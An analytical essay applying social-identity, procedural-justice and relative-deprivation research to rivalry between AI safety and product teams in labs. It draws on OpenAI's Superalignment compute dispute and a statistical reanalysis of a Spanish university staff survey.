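Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by whether they used the vocabulary of safety, ethics or both. Only 9.5 percent used both. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

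The researchers also traced chains of co-authors. Within five steps, a chain connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, against 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random, so the separation is real but moderate. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sat on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the communities, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration therefore comes from how co-authorship works in general. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 percent had published in both fields, so people evidently move between them quite often, though their co-authors seldom move with them.

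Ethics researchers complain that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. In a lab, a responsible-AI specialist who wants to fix a biased product might have more to discuss with the product manager than with an alignment researcher worried about risks in the 2030s.

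Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, thought companies could benefit from such divisions. According to Goldman, she wrote that technology companies can sow division among people who try to hold them accountable, and so disempower them. That is one person's view, and the publication record suggests that much of the division arises without executives encouraging it. Because of the division, a survey asking staff about "the safety team" might get answers about different groups. It is also risky to combine Hao's account, which is mostly about people who feared extreme risks, with the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, whose subjects worked mainly on ethics.

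### Strong attachment without hostility

People can be devoted to their own team without being hostile to other teams. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that attachment to one's own group and hostility to others have different causes, and that hostility requires something beyond attachment, such as a threat. Steve Hinkle and Rupert Brown reviewed studies in 1990 and found that the average correlation between identifying with a group and favouring it over others was close to zero.

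A 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm a rival group. Participants in two small groups could keep their money or put it into either of two pools. One pool paid everyone in the giver's group. The other paid them the same amount and also took money from the rival group. Harming the rivals cost nothing extra, yet most of the money given went to the harmless pool. When members could talk within their group beforehand, they gave more, again favouring the harmless pool.

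Staff can be attached to their team without being less attached to the company. *Multiple Identifications of Employees in an Organization* (2022) cites evidence that employees who identify more with the organisation also tend to be more attached to their work group. Some people may attach easily to any group, or a good employer may produce both feelings. In either case, a manager who tries to weaken team spirit to strengthen loyalty to the company could end up with less of both.

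Ashforth and colleagues report that strong identification makes people more likely to follow their group's norms and to interpret fellow members' actions charitably. Its effect on other teams therefore depends on those norms. The most committed member of an evaluation team may be the easiest for a product manager to work with if the team admires delivering bad news early and clearly, but the same commitment will make every launch harder if the team admires never giving ground. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees preferred to leave the final say to product managers, and a team with that norm could be very close-knit without coming into conflict with other teams.

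## How unfair treatment becomes a group grievance

In the identity account, attachment to a team turns into hostility when members believe the team gets less than it deserves. The perceived unfairness can be in what the team receives, how managers make decisions, or how managers treat people.

### Outcomes, procedures and personal treatment

Fairness of outcomes concerns who gets what. A safety team that asks for 1,000 chips and receives 100 may think the split unfair if the product team gets everything it wanted. Procedural fairness concerns how managers reached the decision. The process is fairer if they heard the safety team's case, applied the same criteria to everyone and explained why it lost than if the team learned of its allocation from a revised spreadsheet. Fairness of personal treatment concerns honesty and respect. An executive who is visibly impatient during an evaluator's presentation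 but then grants the extra week of testing has treated the evaluator badly, even though the outcome is fair.

Staff won't always keep these apart. People who lose tend to suspect the procedure, and a complaint about respect is sometimes really about chips.

### What a procedure implies about standing

People care about fair procedures partly because these improve their chances of getting what they want. In the group-value model, which Allan Lind and Tom Tyler published in 1988, people also treat a procedure as evidence of their standing in a group they value. They conclude that they count if an authority listens, applies the rules evenly and seems to mean well, and that they don't if the authority brushes them off, whatever the outcome.

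Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the two motives in a 1990 experiment. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set their target for a task, some could give it only after the target was announced, too late to change it, and some had no say. Students who spoke afterwards judged the procedure fairer than those who had no say, and students who spoke beforehand judged it fairest, so influence mattered too. Letting the safety team speak at a launch review after executives have fixed the date might therefore placate the team at first, but it would probably stop working once evaluators noticed that their results never changed a launch date.

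The original model is about a person's standing within a group, so explaining a group's grievance takes a further step. In *Organizational respect dampens the impact of group-based relative deprivation*, Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014) explain that when people are thinking of themselves as members of a subgroup, they also care how authorities treat it. A safety researcher whose own manager is always polite can still take offence when an executive jokes about "the safety people".

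Główczewski and Burdziej (2022), in *(In)justice in academia*, asked 315 Polish students whether procedures and grades were fair. Fair procedures strongly predicted whether students saw the university's authorities as legitimate (a standardised coefficient of 0.56), while fair grades hardly did (0.09, which could easily be chance). But the 11 questions about procedures gave a consistent measure, while the three about grades did not, and an inconsistent measure usually makes a factor look less important than it is. The procedure questions also covered whether lecturers were respectful, and the legitimacy questions covered whether lecturers deserve respect. This overlap would raise the coefficient for procedures.

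Główczewski and Burdziej also cite work by Leung and colleagues, which found that when a decision affected a whole group, people who identified strongly with the group cared less about the procedure and more about what the group received. If that holds in an AI lab, a safety team whose members already identify strongly with it will be harder to satisfy with a hearing.

### From comparison to anger

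Relative deprivation theory is based on the observation that people judge what they have by comparing it with what others have. Its classic example comes from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Airmen, who were promoted quickly, were less satisfied with the promotion system than military policemen, who were seldom promoted, apparently because airmen saw so many of their peers moving up. A safety team whose budget is large by university standards can similarly feel deprived if product teams in the same lab get more.

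In 1966 the sociologist Garry Runciman distinguished between feeling worse off than other people and feeling that one's group is worse off than other groups. An alignment researcher who earns less than a friend in product has the first kind of complaint, while one who is very well paid but thinks alignment research gets only the resources that other teams leave over has the second.

Heather Smith, Thomas Pettigrew and colleagues reviewed research on relative deprivation in a 2012 meta-analysis of 293 samples and more than 186,000 people. In their account, people compare themselves or their group with others, conclude that they are worse off, and feel angry and resentful because they think the disadvantage is undeserved. The link between deprivation and its predicted effects was often weak and inconsistent. It was stronger when researchers asked about anger as well as the comparison, when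 they used better measures, and when the deprivation and the outcome both concerned the group or both concerned the individual. For example, deprivation of the group predicted action on the group's behalf. A company that wanted to know whether its safety staff might organise would therefore learn more by asking how the team is treated than by asking about individual salaries.

Osborne, Huo and Smith applied the theory to a real dispute. In 2009, facing a shortfall of more than $584 million, California's public universities put their academics on compulsory unpaid leave, which cut their pay by up to 10 percent. The researchers asked 804 of them whether faculty pay was worse than at comparable universities and less than they deserved, and whether they would talk to the media, sign a petition, attend meetings or support a strike. Among academics who thought the university had little respect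 for their field, each extra point of felt deprivation on a five-point scale was associated with 0.44 points more willingness to protest. Among those who thought their field was well respected, the figure was 0.22. Respect for the subgroup seems to have roughly halved the effect of felt deprivation, although the study surveyed each person only once and measured willingness to protest rather than actual protest.

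Osborne and colleagues also tested whether deprived academics wanted to protest because they had stopped identifying with the university. They found statistical evidence for this explanation, but it accounted for only about 0.02 of the 0.44 link between deprivation and wanting to protest.

Applying this to safety and product teams raises a further problem. The academics were angry with the officials who cut their pay, not with another department. A safety team that blames the chief executive for its budget has a grievance without being in conflict with the product team. Relative deprivation theory explains why people get angry, but whom they blame depends on who they think made the decision and who they think gained from it.

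### When rejection strengthens identification

People who already think of themselves as a team can get angry about its treatment without identifying with it more strongly. The rejection-identification model describes how unfair treatment can also strengthen identification. Nyla Branscombe, Michael Schmitt and Richard Harvey proposed it in 1999, after a survey of 139 African Americans. Those who saw prejudice as a regular cause of bad treatment had lower well-being, but they also identified more strongly as African American, which was associated with higher well-being. People whom a powerful group excludes apparently turn towards others who share their position and benefit somewhat from doing so.

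Safety researchers at an AI lab are well paid and chose their field, so their situation is only remotely comparable to racial discrimination. A 2001 study by Jolanda Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues is a little closer, because it looked at people with body piercings, who had also chosen what set them apart. When the experimenters led them to expect discrimination from mainstream society, they identified more with other people who had piercings. Because the experimenters controlled the expectation, this is better evidence than the 1999 survey that expecting discrimination causes stronger group identification.

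Studies that follow people over time have given mixed results:

- Tracey Cronin and colleagues (2012) followed Latino students in the United States through college and found the predicted sequence, with perceived discrimination followed by stronger ethnic identification.
- Samantha Stronge and colleagues (2016) followed 1,373 Māori in New Zealand and found effects in both directions. Perceived discrimination predicted later identification, and identification predicted later perceptions of discrimination.
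- Eleanor Seaton, Tiffany Yip and Robert Sellers (2009) surveyed 219 African American adolescents three times. Those who reported more discrimination later thought that society held a lower opinion of African Americans. Being African American did not become more central to how they saw themselves.

The third result doesn't fit the model easily, but it fits Lind and Tyler's idea quite well, since the adolescents had learned something about their group's standing without drawing closer to the group. The second result is the main concern in a lab. If committed members of a safety team are quicker to see a refused request as a slight, a survey that finds committed members feeling badly treated can't show whether the commitment or the feeling came first. Probably each leads to the other to some extent.

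### The Superalignment promise

The best-documented grievance of a safety team at an AI lab concerns computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, and gave it four years to find a way to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, later said that this promise had been a key part of recruiting many of its members. Unlike most teams, they had a specific figure to compare their budget with.

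The team also could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Suppose the company had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 2023. Over four years, it would then have had to devote 20 million chip-hours to the problem the team worked on. It could provide 5 million a year, or 1 million a year for three years and 17 million in the fourth, and keep the promise either way. One person interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned which schedule the company had in mind.

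Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got much less, through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between revisions, but leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and others took part in the decisions. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

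The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted for Altman's short-lived firing. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one member with enough political weight to argue for its chips. Another source said that the shortage had been there from the start. Members would have been more likely to see the shortage as punishment, rather than ordinary competition for a scarce resource, if it began after the vote.

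Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, and OpenAI dissolved his team of about 25 and reassigned its members. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes posts in which Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. The Information read this as a complaint about too few resources and too little say, which would make it a grievance about both outcomes and procedure.

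Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted more rigorous testing of the models under development and less reliance on theory about future ones. They were courteous to Leike but did not address the chips. A member of the disbanded team could reasonably have taken their reply as confirmation that the company now valued a different kind of safety work.

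Three months later, after five senators asked about the promise, OpenAI interpreted it differently. The company wrote that it would devote the 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, and that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, but it dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety research in general. Even on the narrow reading, 1 or 2 percent in the first year would not strictly have broken a four-year promise. Refusing the team's requests without ever giving it a schedule was a procedural failure and is harder to defend.

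It is unclear whether this is a group grievance in the sense of the identity account. It has the comparison, the sense of broken entitlement and the anger that the account describes, and Leike spoke of "my team" and contrasted safety with products. However, everyone reported to have refused the chips was a senior leader on the research or technical side, and nobody has shown that a product team received them. Some of the refused capacity may have gone to training new models. The anger also had a practical basis, since the team could not do its experiments without chips.

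The evidence for identity would be stronger if safety staff with no stake in those chips had taken offence on the team's behalf. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from different teams, who had left in the preceding months. But the one he quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo, had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly, which is a judgement about danger rather than about how the team was treated.

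### Safety researchers can usually leave

Tajfel and Turner expected a low-status group to compete openly when its members think their position is illegitimate, can imagine it changing, and cannot easily leave for a better-placed group. Theorists call the last condition impermeability. When the boundary between groups is permeable, an ambitious member can join the better-placed group instead.

Experiments support the idea that closed group boundaries encourage collective protest. In 1990 Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam told participants that they had narrowly failed to get into a privileged group. Participants who believed that the group was closed to people like them favoured disruptive collective protest. If the group admitted even 2 percent of people like them, most preferred to act alone, for instance by asking for another test.

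The Superalignment team met the first two conditions. A public promise made its small share look illegitimate, and its budget changed every quarter, so it could in principle improve. Its members also had excellent job prospects elsewhere. The Information expected rivals to try to hire staff who sympathised with Leike, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. According to a former employee in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of human-level AI had left by August. This is roughly what the theory predicts when people can leave, although the departures had many causes. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that month to concentrate on alignment, said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research.

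A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic's changes employers but keeps the same professional identity, perhaps at a lab where it has higher standing. In Tajfel and Turner's scheme, leaving the group would mean becoming a product manager. Easy movement between labs should therefore reduce open conflict within each lab without weakening anyone's identification with safety work. It also makes a calm safety team hard to interpret, because its angriest members may have left.

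Leaving can also be expensive. Until OpenAI changed its terms in 2024, departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. A researcher who is on a work visa, or whose savings are mostly in company stock, is less free to leave than a famous co-founder, and on this theory would have more reason to stay and fight.

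### Clear divisions can also weaken the link

*Faultlines, fairness, and fighting* (Spell, Bezrukova and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 42 work groups. Where people thought rewards were unfair, they more often faced incompatible demands in their jobs, and this in turn went with more disagreement about the work. These links were weaker in groups with strong faultlines, where several differences between members line up and can split the group into "us" and "them". The points above would lead one to expect the most trouble in such groups, and Katerina Bezrukova, one of the researchers, conceded in Social Science Space's *Faultlines, Fairness, and Fighting* (2011) that the finding "may seem counterintuitive".

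A likely explanation comes from a 2010 paper by Bezrukova, Chester Spell and Jamie Perry, in which strong faultlines also weakened the link between injustice and psychological distress. People in a clear subgroup have colleagues who understand the complaint and help them cope. An evaluator who has lost an argument about a launch date can complain to other evaluators, and may then have less need to reopen the argument with the product manager.

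The 2011 result concerns disagreement about tasks within a single work group, which is quite different from hostility between departments. Bezrukova also noted the lack of data over time as a limitation. Faultlines may also create some of the unfairness that they help people cope with. Antino and Rico found in *Structuring Reality through the Faultlines Lens* that teams perceived less fairness when faultlines were active, meaning that members noticed the split. The effect was weaker in teams with a clear structure.

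The two findings are compatible because one is about how much unfairness people see and the other is about how they respond to it. In a launch group divided between evaluators and product managers, staff might notice more unfairness but quarrel less about it. A manager who judged the group by how much it quarrelled would then think it healthier than it was.

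## The combined model and its test on 466 university staff

Most research on the identity account tests one link at a time, such as whether unfair treatment strengthens identification with a group. In *Intergroup Discrimination as a Predictor of Conflict within the Same Organization*, Fernández-Salinero and Topa (2019) combined unfair treatment, team identification and conflict in a single model and added identification with the whole organisation. They tested the model on administrative staff at a Spanish public university. Their study appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing the whole account in a workplace, but the published figures contain errors and support much weaker conclusions than the paper draws.

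### The staff and the questionnaire

Spanish public universities employ academics, who teach and do research, and administration and services staff, whose work ranges from personnel to computing. Academics have higher status, and administrators cannot simply transfer into academic posts. The study built on earlier research at a Spanish university, where administrators described themselves as friendly, hard-working and undervalued, and most often called academics overbearing.

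Staff received the questionnaire by private letter and dropped their answers into letterboxes on the university's campuses. Of the 466 who took part, about 70 percent were permanent civil servants, more than two fifths had worked there for over 15 years, and 1 percent had a doctorate. Fernández-Salinero and Topa don't report how many people received the letter, so the response rate is unknown. Staff with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

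The paper measured perceived unfair treatment, which it calls perceived discrimination, with three statements, such as "Administrative and services staff are not respected enough within the organization". The conflict questions covered, for example, whether the two groups had trouble communicating and whether academics kept remarking on how good administrators' working conditions were.

They measured both kinds of identification by adapting a scale that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992 after surveying 297 alumni of a religious college. People rate how far they agree with six statements, including that criticism of the college feels like a personal insult, that its successes are their successes, and that they say "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. *A study of the effects of job insecurity on organizational citizenship behavior* gives the reliability of the original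 answers as 0.87, where reliability is how closely the answers to a scale's questions agree and 1 is the maximum. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale* reports that the statements measured a single thing in samples from the United States, Turkey and Romania.

Researchers can use the scale for a different group by changing the name in each statement. In *How Ethical Leadership Promotes Knowledge Sharing*, people answered the same questions about their school and then about their work group. However, anyone who tends to agree with such statements will score high on both versions.

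Fernández-Salinero and Topa describe the answer scale as running from 1 to 5, yet they report averages of 5.19 for identification with the university and 5.59 for identification with administrative staff. A companion survey, *On the Relationship between Perceived Conflict and Interactional Justice* (Fernández-Salinero, Navarro Abal and Topa, 2019), used a scale from 1 to 7 for the same conflict questions. The administrators almost certainly answered on that scale too. The slip doesn't affect the correlations.

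### The model as two equations

Fernández-Salinero and Topa predicted that staff who perceive more unfair treatment would also perceive more conflict. They expected team identification to carry some of this effect, as a mediator, and organisational identification to change how much team identification carries, as a moderator. Statisticians call this combination moderated mediation.

Let X be perceived unfair treatment, M team identification, W organisational identification and Y perceived conflict. The model is then:

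M = a₀ + a₁X + a₂W + a₃XW

Y = c₀ + c′X + bM

In the equation for M, an extra point of unfair treatment changes team identification by a₁ + a₃W, which depends on how strongly the person identifies with the organisation (W). In the equation for Y, an extra point of team identification changes conflict by b. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of unfair treatment on conflict, (a₁ + a₃W)b. For the identity account to hold, b must be positive and a₃ negative, so that the indirect effect shrinks as W rises.

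The coefficient c′ is the direct effect, the part of the effect that does not pass through team identification. It is not multiplied by W, so the model assumes that organisational identification does not change the direct effect.

### Reworking the published figures

Anyone can check most of the results from the correlations, averages and standard deviations that Fernández-Salinero and Topa published:

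| | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with X | Correlation with M | Correlation with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment (X) | 4.95 | 1.43 | | | |
| Team identification (M) | 5.59 | 1.07 | 0.15 | | |
| Organisational identification (W) | 5.19 | 1.15 | −0.11 | 0.44 | |
| Conflict (Y) | 4.85 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 | −0.02 |

The coefficients below are recalculated from this table unless they are described as printed. Because the table gives correlations to only two decimals, the last digit of each recalculated coefficient could be slightly off.

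Unfair treatment and team identification correlate at 0.15, so estimating the direct effect of unfair treatment on conflict requires holding team identification constant. In standard deviations, that effect is (0.69 − 0.23 × 0.15) / (1 − 0.15²) = 0.67. Multiplying by 1.00/1.43 converts it to 0.47 scale points, which matches the printed figure. The printed standard error of 0.23 must be a misprint for 0.023, because 0.23 would give a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.92, whereas the printed interval runs from 0.42 to 0.51.

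One extra point of unfair treatment goes with 0.15 × 1.07/1.43 = 0.112 extra points of team identification. For the link from team identification to conflict, the same method as before gives (0.23 − 0.69 × 0.15) / (1 − 0.15²) = 0.129 standard deviations, or 0.121 scale points. The indirect effect of unfair treatment on conflict through team identification is therefore 0.112 × 0.121, or about 0.014.

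The paper gives the indirect effect through team identification as 0.13, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.03. An estimate cannot lie that far outside its own interval, so 0.13 looks like a misprint, perhaps for 0.013. The total effect of unfair treatment on conflict is about 0.48, and team identification accounts for 0.014 of that, or roughly 3 percent. If the printed 0.13 were right, the share would be more than a fifth.

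**The moderation.** The printed value of a₃ is −0.09. At an average level of organisational identification, the table implies that an extra point of unfair treatment goes with 0.150 extra points of team identification. (This is more than the 0.112 above because it holds organisational identification constant. It also assumes that people's scores spread fairly evenly on both sides of the average.) For other levels of W, the effect of unfair treatment on team identification is 0.617 − 0.09W:

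| Identification with the university | Effect of unfair treatment on team identification | Indirect effect on conflict | Total effect on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average (4.04) | 0.254 | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Average (5.19) | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.487 |
| One standard deviation above average (6.34) | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.475 |

These indirect effects fit the intervals that Fernández-Salinero and Topa report for low, medium and high identification with the university. The indirect effect drops by about four fifths from the top row to the bottom row, as the identity account predicts. But it is very small even in the top row, so the total effect drops by only 5 percent.

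### Identifying with the university did not go with less conflict

Fernández-Salinero and Topa's table shows almost no correlation (−0.02) between organisational identification and conflict. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that staff perceive less conflict when they identify more with the organisation, or their advice that leaders promote a healthy organisational identification. In their model, stronger organisational identification weakens the indirect effect, which is how steeply conflict rises with unfair treatment through team identification, not how much conflict there is.

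The model predicts slightly more conflict among staff who identify with the university, because they also tend to identify with administrative staff (team identification), which raises conflict in the model. The two kinds of identification correlate at +0.44. At an average level of unfair treatment, each extra point of identification with the university goes with 0.43 extra points of team identification. At the highest possible rating for unfair treatment, the figure is still about 0.25.

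A direct comparison gives a similar result. Among staff who felt the same degree of unfair treatment, identification with the university and conflict correlate at about +0.08, which could easily be chance. The correlation disappears when team identification is also held constant.

The +0.44 also fits badly with the paper's description of staff as seeing themselves as members of a work group instead of the university. Some of it may come from asking near-identical questions about both groups. Still, it agrees with earlier evidence that people who are attached to their organisation tend to be attached to their work group too.

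Identification with the organisation could still weaken the direct effect, which makes up about 97 percent of the total, if employees who feel they belong to the company are more forgiving of colleagues who get a better deal. The model excludes this possibility by assumption, and the published figures are not enough to test it. Someone with the original data could do so in a few minutes by adding W and XW to the equation for conflict.

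### The order of events

Fernández-Salinero and Topa surveyed each person only once, so the causal order in their model comes from theory. Other causal orders would fit the same correlations equally well.

Sherif expected conflict to strengthen loyalty within a group. If unfair treatment leads to conflict and conflict leads to team identification, then unfair treatment and team identification should be nearly uncorrelated among people who report the same amount of conflict. The figures in the table fit this, since the correlation falls from 0.15 to about −0.01 with conflict held constant. This explanation is, if anything, tidier than the paper's. Alternatively, committed team members may be quicker to notice unfair treatment and see conflict for that reason. In that case, perceived unfairness accounts for about 44 percent of the link between team identification and conflict. Percentages like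 this can't show which order is right, because each one assumes an order.

Later in 2019, Fernández-Salinero and Topa reversed part of the causal order in the companion survey, treating conflict as the cause and fair treatment by the authorities as the outcome.

Even with the variables in the right order, a single survey can give a badly wrong estimate of a mediator's role. Maxwell and Cole (2007), in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, illustrate this with invented data on 100 families. In their example, depressed parents may raise their children in ways that make the children depressed too. Problematic parenting seemed to account for 19 percent of the link between parents' and children's depression in a single survey, but it accounted for 88 percent when the same families were followed over three surveys.

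A survey score reflects old events as well as recent ones. An administrator's attachment to colleagues in May might come mostly from 15 years of shared lunches, and only slightly from an insult in April. A single survey can't separate the old attachment from any recent change. With a follow-up survey, researchers can compare that person's attachment with its earlier level.

So the 3 percent for team identification may be too low, but it may also be too high, because a variable can look like a strong mediator in a single survey and mediate nothing over time. *Mediators of the Pain–Depression Relationship in Adults with Chronic Pain* reviews 34 studies, 27 of which measured all their variables at the same time. It notes that several apparent mediators did not hold up consistently in studies that followed people over time.

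### Overlapping questions and only one side

The correlation of 0.69 between unfair treatment and conflict is suspiciously high for two different things. Inconsistent answers usually lower correlations, and researchers can estimate the correlation without that effect by dividing the observed figure by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Here that gives 0.69 / √(0.83 × 0.73), or about 0.89, which is so high that the two sets of questions hardly measure separate things.

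The wording of the conflict questions helps explain why. Someone who says that academics keep remarking on administrators' good working conditions is reporting conflict, but could just as well be describing a lack of respect. Asking how often academics had ignored a request or missed a deadline that administrators depended on would probably have given a lower correlation. Fernández-Salinero and Topa accept that self-reports leave out objective events and suggest structured observation.

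A person's mood or general unhappiness at work could also affect all of their answers. An administrator with a bad manager might rate the university as unfair and academics as difficult even if neither had changed.

The survey also covered only administrators, the lower-status group. One group can perceive a conflict that the other hasn't noticed, so the administrators' answers are valid evidence of their own views. They don't show whether academics felt obstructed, or whether the university gave administrators less than they were due. *Interethnic Workplace Conflict* avoids part of this problem by asking both Italian and immigrant factory workers how they saw each other.

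### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest study is the companion survey of 308 academics at a Spanish public university, although its moderator was job satisfaction rather than organisational identification. Fernández-Salinero and colleagues found that academics who perceived more conflict thought the authorities treated them less fairly. In the simple version of the model, identification with fellow academics did not mediate this link (estimate 0.01, interval −0.05 to 0.06).

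When they added job satisfaction as a moderator, conflict was associated with stronger team identification among academics whose job satisfaction was low or middling, but not clearly among the most satisfied. That could mean team identification matters only when people are unhappy at work. It could also be a chance finding, which becomes more likely as researchers test more moderators.

Researchers originally designed the questions about unfair treatment for a survey of workers at 20 shipyard subcontractors. They wanted to explain why workers identified with their subcontractor, the shipyard, both or neither. Perceived discrimination made no significant difference, contrary to their hypothesis, and neither did competition between the subcontractors. The university model depends on a link from unfair treatment to identification, which the shipyard survey did not find.

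The idea that the two identifications affect relations between groups differently has better support. Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and subgroup identification*, found that bias against another group rose with identification with the subgroup and fell with identification with the larger group containing both. Such bias does not amount to conflict, though.

### What carries over to AI labs

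University administrators resemble safety staff in that they work alongside a group that often has more prestige, they depend on that group's cooperation, and many think the organisation undervalues them. The differences are at least as important. Administrators in permanent civil-service posts are unlikely to join a higher-status group, whereas safety researchers can usually find work at another lab. Many safety researchers also have the same training as the people who build the models. Evaluators are often employed to object to another team's work, unlike university personnel officers.

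For these reasons, neither the 3 percent nor the total effect of 0.48 is a forecast for an AI lab. Fernández-Salinero and Topa also comment on large employers and on power distance (how far people accept unequal power), but they did not compare employers of different sizes or different cultures.

The study does give a lab a usable set of questions and a model specific enough to be proved wrong. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that the supposed cause has to come before the mediator, and the mediator before the outcome, so a better test would measure them in that order. A lab might ask about unfair treatment in January, team identification in April and conflict in July. To deal with the problem that Maxwell and Cole describe, it would also have to ask about identification and conflict at the start, so that it did not mistake existing attachments and quarrels for new ones.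 Product staff should answer the same questions.

A single lab might well have too few safety staff to show whether identifying with the company makes any difference. Among the 466 university staff, the moderation effect was −0.09, with a standard error of 0.03. With 100 people answering similarly, the standard error would be about 0.065, and researchers could not tell the same effect from chance. Several labs would probably have to pool their answers.

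## What a shared organisational identity does to the conflict

In the university survey, identifying with the whole organisation made almost no difference to how much conflict staff perceived. Experiments suggest it can have a larger effect, either reducing conflict or increasing it. People treat rivals better once they see them as members of one larger group, but people attached to that group also care more about how its leaders treat them.

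### Making one group out of two

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the common ingroup identity model, in which people still favour their own group but come to count more people as members of it. If a safety researcher starts to see a product manager as a fellow member of the company, the manager should receive some of the goodwill that the researcher already has for insiders.

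Gaertner, Mann and colleagues tested the idea on 360 students in *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (1989). Teams of three chose a name and ranked objects from a crashed plane by their usefulness for surviving a Minnesota winter. The researchers then paired the teams. Some pairs sat in alternating seats, picked a joint name and worked out a joint answer. If it beat the answer of another group of six, all six students entered a $10 lottery. Other pairs kept their old names, sat on opposite sides of the table and competed against each other. In the remaining sessions, each student took a nickname, sat at a separate table and competed alone.

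Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 for likeability, honesty, cooperativeness and value to the discussion:

| How the researchers treated the six students | Rating of own original team | Rating of the other team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As two teams | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| As one group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| As six individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Making the students one group narrowed the gap mainly by improving their opinion of the other team, while treating them as individuals narrowed it mainly by worsening their opinion of their own team. A lab that dispersed its safety team might reduce rivalry in the second, less attractive way, by weakening the ties among safety staff without creating warmer ones with anyone else.

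The students in the joint groups were also cooperating, and had already heard that they had won. Sherif's theory of conflicting interests would predict warmer ratings from cooperation and success alone. Gaertner and colleagues reply that in an earlier experiment, changing only the seating of two cooperating teams made students feel more like one group and less inclined to vote for a leader from their own team. This supports their case, although within the joint groups the correlation between feeling like one group and bias was weak, at −0.18.

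Each joint group also had a rival to beat, the other group of six. Stone and Crisp list a shared threat as one of the things that can create a common identity, along with equal-status contact, institutional norms and a good mood. A lab could unite its teams against a competing lab in the same way, but racing that competitor is often why the safety team has so little time for testing.

Better opinions of the other team can also lead to more help for its members. *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, describes a 1997 experiment in which students could put up posters for someone who had fallen ill. When the researchers kept two groups separate, students agreed to put up an average of 4.83 posters for a member of their own group and 2.25 for a member of the other. When the groups were merged, the figures were 3.08 and 3.92. The simple average was nearly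 the same in both cases (3.54 and 3.50), so the merger redistributed help without increasing it. If labs work the same way, evaluators who think of everyone as one company would spend more time on product engineers' problems and less on each other's.

Company mergers are a closer comparison. In the 1990s, Gaertner, Dovidio and Betty Bachman surveyed 229 bank executives who had been through a merger. Executives who felt the merged bank was a single group were less anxious about dealing with people from the other bank and less biased against them. But the survey couldn't show whether feeling like one group improved relations or resulted from them.

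The terms of a merger also seem to affect how committed employees feel. In a 1997 study by Gary Mottola and colleagues, people who imagined working for a merging company expected to be more committed if both firms gave way to something new than if one absorbed the other. In actual mergers, staff of the dominant firm transfer their loyalty to the new organisation more readily than staff of the dominated one. When a research lab hires hundreds of product staff, its early safety researchers may feel that another company has absorbed theirs, even though there was no merger.

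*Interethnic Workplace Conflict* found that factory workers who identified more with the firm perceived less conflict, with correlations of about −0.3 among both Italians and immigrants. But one of the two questions about identification asked whether workers felt respected by the organisation, so the answers may partly reflect fair treatment.

### When stressing the larger group backfires

Gaertner's student teams had only just formed, so their members had little to lose by merging. Hornsey and Hogg (2000) studied humanities students and maths and science students at one university, groups that probably meant more to their members. The students worked on a decision task without meeting each other, while the researchers drew their attention to the university, to their field, to both or to neither. Among 178 students, bias was strongest when only the university was emphasised and weakest when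 both the university and the field were. An experiment with another 135 students produced the same pattern.

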